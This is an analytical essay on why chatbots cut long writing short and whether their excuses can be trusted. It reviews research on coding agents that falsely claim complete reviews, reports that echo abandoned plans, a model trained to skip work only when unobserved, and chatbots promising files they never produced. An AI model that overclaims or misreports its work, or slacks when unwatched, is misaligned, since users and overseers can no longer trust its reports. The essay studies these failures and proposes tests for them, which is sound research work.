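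Base models also stop early because they treat the request as an unfinished document and add a short ending. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) call these cases "completion traps" in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. When a prompt asked for a creative solution to the problems of an overworked student, Llama-3.1-8B added a question about what she should do, and Gemma-3-12B added a note about partial credit, as though the prompt came from an exam. Some coding prompts ended with the symbols that close a block of code, and the models produced nothing, apparently because they treated the symbols as the end of the document. The researchers had to delete the symbols from those prompts.

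Each of these replies would lower a model's average length without involving reluctance. Sample exchanges should make such replies rarer, but may not eliminate them.

Cheng and colleagues also compared base models with the assistants made from them on story prompts, generating 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. The average lengths below are their measure of the total uncertainty in an answer divided by the uncertainty per token.

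| Model | Average story, base model | Average story, assistant | Base-model stories that reached the 4,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 350 tokens | 550 tokens | 0.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 660 tokens | 440 tokens | 3.25% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 330 tokens | 1,120 tokens | 0.66% |

Post-training made the average story longer for two of the models and shorter for Llama. None of the assistants' 30,000 stories reached the cap, although some of the base models' stories did, so post-training seems to have eliminated the longest answers even where it raised the average. This fits the view that example answers impose a ceiling on length, which an average like those in LIFEBench would not show. The lost answers may not have been good stories, because the base models' longer outputs tended to become more predictable, which can mean repetition.

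When Cheng and colleagues gave the assistants an unfinished sentence to continue, they sometimes commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing it. PC Gamer's reporter got similar questions when he asked for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. Post-training seems to bring out this habit, since it depends on treating the text as a message from a user.

### Models that have never read a chatbot

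Nobody seems to have published a decisive test of where stalling on long writing comes from, but several would be feasible. The easiest would be to send LIFEBench's requests to the first LLaMA model and to Pythia. Both have context windows of only 2,048 tokens, so neither can write 8,192 words. They could still produce a refusal or a request for two weeks to do the work, because these usually come in the first few sentences.

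A more thorough version could use talkie, a base model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers both models for download and describes the modern one as intended for controlled comparisons.

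A researcher could give both models the same letter from an editor who wants a novel, then count how often the continuation is a promise, an excuse or an opening chapter. If talkie promised a manuscript as often as its twin did, chatbot text would not be needed to explain the promises. That result alone would show only that the models reproduce how authors answer editors. The researcher should also address the letter to others, such as a clerk who copies manuscripts or a machine that prints stories on demand. If the models had the machine ask for two weeks as well, they would be extending the human habit to a character with no reason for it.

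The two models differ in more than their exposure to chatbots. Talkie's training text is full of scanning errors, and its mix of books, newspapers and letters differs from what is on the web. Two models trained on web pages, one with text up to 2021 and the other with text up to 2026, would match more closely. The researcher should also avoid the conversational version of talkie, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge its answers and to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version was "speaking in listicles".

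### Removing the missed deadlines

Researchers could also train a small model on text with every exchange about late work removed. They would train a second model on the full text and a third on text with the same number of unrelated documents removed, to check whether losing data has an effect in itself. If the first model made no promises or excuses but the other two did, the habit would have come from the exchanges about late work.

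The filtering would be difficult. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to exclude text from after 1930, yet talkie can still give some details of the Second World War. Apologies for lateness are harder to recognise than modern facts, and they appear in novels, emails and customer reviews. Researchers would also have to remove whole exchanges. If they deleted only the apologies, the training text would contain unanswered reminders from editors, which might teach the model to ignore requests. Adding texts would be easier than removing them, as the experiments with spreadsheet stories showed, but it would show only that such texts can create a habit, not that they created ChatGPT's.

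### Following one model through post-training

The third approach is to save copies of one model after pretraining, after training on example answers and after the reward stage, then give each copy the same requests. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for harmful requests, extracting an internal refusal direction from a base model, a version trained on example answers and the finished assistant. For long writing, researchers would also have to count promises and false progress reports at each stage, with and without a description of an AI assistant in the prompt.

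Looking inside the copies could show whether post-training creates a new mechanism or strengthens an old one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that removing one direction stopped 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests. Kissane and colleagues then removed the same kind of direction from base models. This nearly eliminated refusals in the small Qwen and Gemma models but didn't work in the older LLaMA. So post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in the two newer models, and may have built a partly new one in the oldest. Researchers could repeat these experiments with a direction taken from refusals of very long requests.

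Lin and colleagues ran Llama-2's chat version on 1,000 questions and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice matched the chat version's for 77.7% of tokens. The two differed most near the start of an answer, so that may be the place to look for the effects of later training. The differences often involved words such as "sorry" and "cannot". Changing the first word could therefore turn a story into an apology, which the base model would have continued in much the same way. The answers were only a few hundred words long, so they don't show whether the models still agree at word 5,000.

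To test for early endings, researchers could give every copy the same finished 10,000-word story and record the probability of the end token after each scene. A rise from 2% to 10% between two copies would show that the training between them had made the model more likely to stop. The models wouldn't have to write anything, so short sample answers and completion traps would affect the result much less.

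## Do the model's excuses explain anything?

Chatbots that failed to deliver a long text often gave a reason. ChatGPT told TechRadar's editor that his question had "paused the build", and it told Chapman that it was not designed for long-term analysis. OpenAI's o1-mini cited the limited capacity of a single response. If models could reliably explain why they stopped, researchers could ask them and skip most of the experiments with caps, outlines and base models.

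Such an excuse has three main possible explanations. The model may have some information about what stopped it and report this accurately. It may instead produce a plausible story from the reasons people usually give when a manuscript is missing. Or training may have made the excuse common because graders preferred answers that contained it. These explanations can overlap, since a plausible story sometimes happens to be true, and reward can reinforce a phrase the model learned from human text.

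These explanations still predict different things. Suppose a model writes a 1,400-word lighthouse story and blames the platform's output limit for its length. If that is a true report, the excuse should disappear once a researcher raises the limit. If it is a plausible story, it should depend mostly on the question, so "Did something break?" gets an answer about a fault and "Was it too long?" gets one about length. If reward shaped it, it should lean toward whatever looks best to a grader and change when the developer changes the grading.

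### What the model has to go on

When a user asks why a story was so short, the model can reread the story, which shows where it ended but not how probable the end token was at each scene break. A stranger reading the same conversation would have to guess at the reason. The model may have an advantage, because it has access to much of the internal activity that went into the story and could in principle draw on it. Nobody seems to have tested whether models do this when they explain why a story was short.

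The effects of training are even harder for a model to report. A penalty on long answers changes the model's internal numbers but leaves no record of the penalty. A model that stopped early for this reason might easily write that it stopped to keep the story engaging.

Excuses about the chatbot's setup are the most likely to be true. ChatGPT was right when it told TechRadar's editor that it couldn't work after a turn had ended. But many articles and forum posts explain this limit, so the model could have learned it from them without observing anything about itself.

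### Claims of finished work

Coding agents are easier to check than chatbots because their software logs every file they open and every command they run. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into each model's context window, and the researchers counted a file as read if the model had seen even one line unique to that file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

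The instructions asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything. It didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and it disclosed the gap in only 19.6%.

The agents' reports were much more accurate about what they had found than about how much they had read. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

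These rates come from deliberately demanding jobs, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary use. They checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew when challenged, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place.

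An agent's report may also match its plan more closely than it matches its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used 5,851 sessions from the same public collection, so their results are not independent of Yang's. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report four claims. They sorted planned, executed and reported steps into six types, such as reading and writing, and compared the sequences. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log of its actions, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

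Part of that correlation is built into the measure. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. But in the sessions with the largest departures from the plan, reports usually resembled the abandoned plan more than the work that replaced it, and the measure doesn't force that result. A chatbot with the same tendency might announce twelve chapters, write five and report twelve, much as most models in LIFEBench reported word counts skewed toward the requested length.

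### Does reward produce the false claims?

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for appearing to finish. A grader who sees only the final message can't tell whether the model completed a review or only claimed to, and may give an honest report of partial work a lower score. The more tedious the job, the more effort a model saves by only claiming to have done it. The same holds for fiction, where writing "Chapter 12 is finished" takes a few tokens and writing the chapter takes thousands.

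The best-known case is OpenAI's o3. In 2025 the research group Transluce investigated a pre-release version and found that it claimed actions it had never taken and defended those claims when challenged. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the file-review test were released after that change, but in 93.6% of their incomplete runs they still made a false claim or didn't mention what they had left unfinished. Either the new training didn't carry over to long reviews, or reward was only part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether reward causes the false claims.

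Differences between companies' models suggest that something after pretraining matters. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or, in 59% of cases, falsely claimed that its review was complete. Grok-4.6 made that false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. Both models learned from enormous amounts of human text, so post-training is a likelier source of the difference, though each model also ran in its own company's software.

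Reward doesn't explain some false statements well. For example, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, a detail that probably came from human text. Zhang and colleagues also found that o1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently reported fewer words than they had written. Rewarding a model for looking finished would not train it to understate its work.

### From code reviews to novels

These findings apply only partly to a chatbot asked for a novel. When an agent writes its report, the record of its actions is usually still in its context. A chatbot asked on Tuesday about Monday's screenplay has no such record, because it did no work in between. It therefore has less to base an accurate account on than the agents, whose reports were often wrong.

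On the other hand, a false claim about a novel is easier to catch than one about an agent's work, because anyone can count the words in a story, while a gap in the agent's work may be hidden among hundreds of actions. Graders who read the answer should therefore rarely reward a model for calling 1,400 words a full-length novel. They are more likely to be fooled when the chatbot claims the text is in a file, because then they have no words to count.

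The agent studies mostly involve work that was partly done, while in several of the chatbot cases the model had done nothing, so the studies' percentages can't be used to estimate how often chatbots make false progress reports about fiction. The studies do show that a confident report of finished work is weak evidence that the work was done, even from leading models in 2026.

### Asking a model why it stops

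The closest test of excuses for incomplete work used lists instead of stories. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to be lazy. When asked to translate or sort 8 to 14 simple items, it stopped after roughly 25% to 60% of them, but only if the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. They trained a second copy to finish every list when given the same requests.

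They then asked both copies why they sometimes stopped partway, and supplied the start of the answer, such as "Honestly, the real reason I truncate multi-item tasks is". Other prompts had the model continue a text about an assistant with this habit. Each copy answered each of the ten prompts 100 times. A judge model counted an answer as an admission if it acknowledged the habit, described it in recognisable detail or offered a plausible cause. The two copies made admissions at indistinguishable rates, although only one had the habit.

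This is strong evidence that a model can fluently explain a habit it doesn't have. It is weaker evidence about answers to neutral questions, because an answer that begins with "the real reason I truncate" already assumes that the model truncates. The prompts also lacked the cue that triggered the habit. But users ask leading questions too, such as "Why do you keep stopping?", and the easiest reply is to accept the assumption and give a reason.

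*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports how six leading models explained their mistakes after misjudging which of several texts a teenager had written. The researchers told the models the right answer before asking for an explanation. Only 4 of 603 sessions contained language blaming the text or the setup. ChatGPT blamed outside causes more readily in the reported cases, such as when it told PC Gamer's reporter that its PDF tools were unavailable. Perhaps models blame themselves when the user has already established what went wrong, and otherwise blame something else. Researchers could test this by varying how much the user discloses before asking.

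DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, but it also had the lowest accuracy when it judged texts without knowing who wrote them, and the highest stated confidence. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a readout of the model's processing. That goes a little further than the result supports, because a model could describe its bias correctly and still be unable to correct it, as people often are. The result does show that an impressive self-diagnosis is not a sign of good judgement.

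### Why a confession is not better evidence

After three days of promises, ChatGPT told Chapman that it hadn't started. The usual reason to trust a confession is that people rarely admit to something embarrassing unless it is true, but this doesn't apply to a chatbot, which has no reputation to lose in the conversation. The confession also came from the same process as the promises. A chatbot is likely to respond with an estimate if asked when the work will be ready and with an admission if asked about honesty.

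The confession was probably true, because ordinary chatbots do no work between messages. Chapman could have known this on the first day without asking the model. His question might have produced the same confession even if the model had been running a real background job.

A model's confession is informative only to the extent that the model confesses more often when it has done the thing than when it hasn't. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested whether three models would confess to traits they had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, depending on the trait, and two Qwen models on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since models do invent citations without special training. Still, the large gap between models suggests that willingness to confess depends partly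 on conversational style.

Training can make confessions more informative. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained to confess when it broke the rules. In five tests for hallucination (inventing facts), it hallucinated and admitted it 39.2% of the time, hallucinated without admitting it 2.9% of the time, and confessed falsely 11% of the time. So it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, and about 78% of its confessions were true.

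That second figure depends on how common hallucinations are. The model falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't hallucinated. If these rates stayed the same but only 5% of answers contained a hallucination, fewer than one confession in five would be true. A confession is much more likely to be true when the user has already waited three days for a file, because the missing file suggests a hallucination even before the model confesses.

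Records can't always settle the matter afterwards either. Yang and colleagues collected 395 cases in which a coding agent withdrew or corrected a claim after a user challenged it. In 56 of these, the logs did not show what had happened, so neither the original claim nor the retraction could be confirmed.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A model's written reasoning may be better evidence than an excuse. The model processes that reasoning while it writes the story, so a remark such as "I should keep this short" can affect the length, whereas an excuse written afterward can't.

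In the most detailed published example of reasoning about length, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to expand a five-sentence story about a trip to the beach to 8,192 words. In its reasoning, the model divided the story into nine sections and gave each a target word count, including about 1,000 for the introduction and 400 for the conclusion. It drafted the sections in turn and succeeded, delivering 8,961 words. In the printed excerpts, the model never treats the length as a reason to do less.

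The model's reasoning about a 1,024-word version of the same story is less reassuring, because it shows that reasoning can look careful and still misdescribe the text. The model counted the words in its draft sentence by sentence, but it counted ten in the first sentence, which has nine. It eventually wrote "1024 words exactly", but the story it delivered has 1,088.

Zhang and colleagues chose Claude partly because o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't reveal their reasoning. The o3-mini traces would be the most useful here because it refused so many of the longest requests, but outsiders can't read them.

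No published trace seems to show a model deciding that a story would be too long to write. The nearest examples come from puzzles, such as DeepSeek-R1's remark that listing the Tower of Hanoi moves by hand was "impossible". In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), models working through reasoning problems in a single run of up to 64,000 tokens often wrote that they were giving up. The paper treats this as a sign that performance gets worse as the text grows. On that interpretation, the models wrote this because they had difficulty with a long context, which needn't involve reluctance to continue.

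If such a trace about a story turned up, it might not give the real reason for the story's length. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' written reasoning left out what had driven the answer. The model might also settle on a short story first and justify it afterwards, as the title of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) suggests. A researcher could test for this by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and having the model write the story from there. If the story is already short when the reasoning is cut off before the remark about length, the remark didn't shorten it. The researcher could also replace "this would be too long" with "there is plenty of room". A longer story would show that the remark had influenced the length.

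### Checking an excuse without trusting it

The evidence needed depends on what the excuse claims.

| Excuse for a missing or short story | Independent check |
|---|---|
| "The file kept failing to upload" | The log of tool calls, which shows whether the model tried to upload anything |
| "That exceeds the platform's limit" | The provider's output limit and the recorded reason for stopping |
| "I thought you wanted something brief" | The same request with a plain statement that the full length matters |
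| "I lost track of the length" | A version with a marker after every 100 words |
| "I found it tedious" | An internal state that rises with tedium and shortens the story when researchers strengthen it |

Logs are the most direct evidence where they exist, but they need careful reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught only 60% when it was given the logs and simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a smaller model was too lenient as a judge. It accepted about two-thirds of a sample of claims, while a human reader accepted 36%.

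Changing the prompt can reveal causes that no model has mentioned. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models reason less about maths problems when the input is long or the problem is part of a longer conversation. With a long input, the reasoning up to the first possible answer was 12.4% shorter and the reasoning after it was 36.1% shorter, so the models mainly cut back on work after they had an answer. The researchers measured the text and didn't ask the models for an explanation. A user can test a rushed ending in the same way, by asking for the story again in a new conversation and checking whether the ending is still rushed.

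Researchers can also test an excuse by asking the model to predict what it would do without the obstacle. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers ask models how seeing a film's poster would change their guess at its genre, then compare the prediction with the models' actual guesses after seeing it. They also reword the question to check whether the phrasing affects the prediction. If a model gives the output limit as its excuse, a researcher could ask how much it would write with a limit of 96,000 words, then set that limit in a new chat. If it predicts 10,000 words and writes 1,400 again, the limit wasn't the reason. A correct prediction would support the excuse, but the model might also have written more because the new prompt mentioned a large number, so the researcher would need a control prompt that mentions 96,000 words in an unrelated way.
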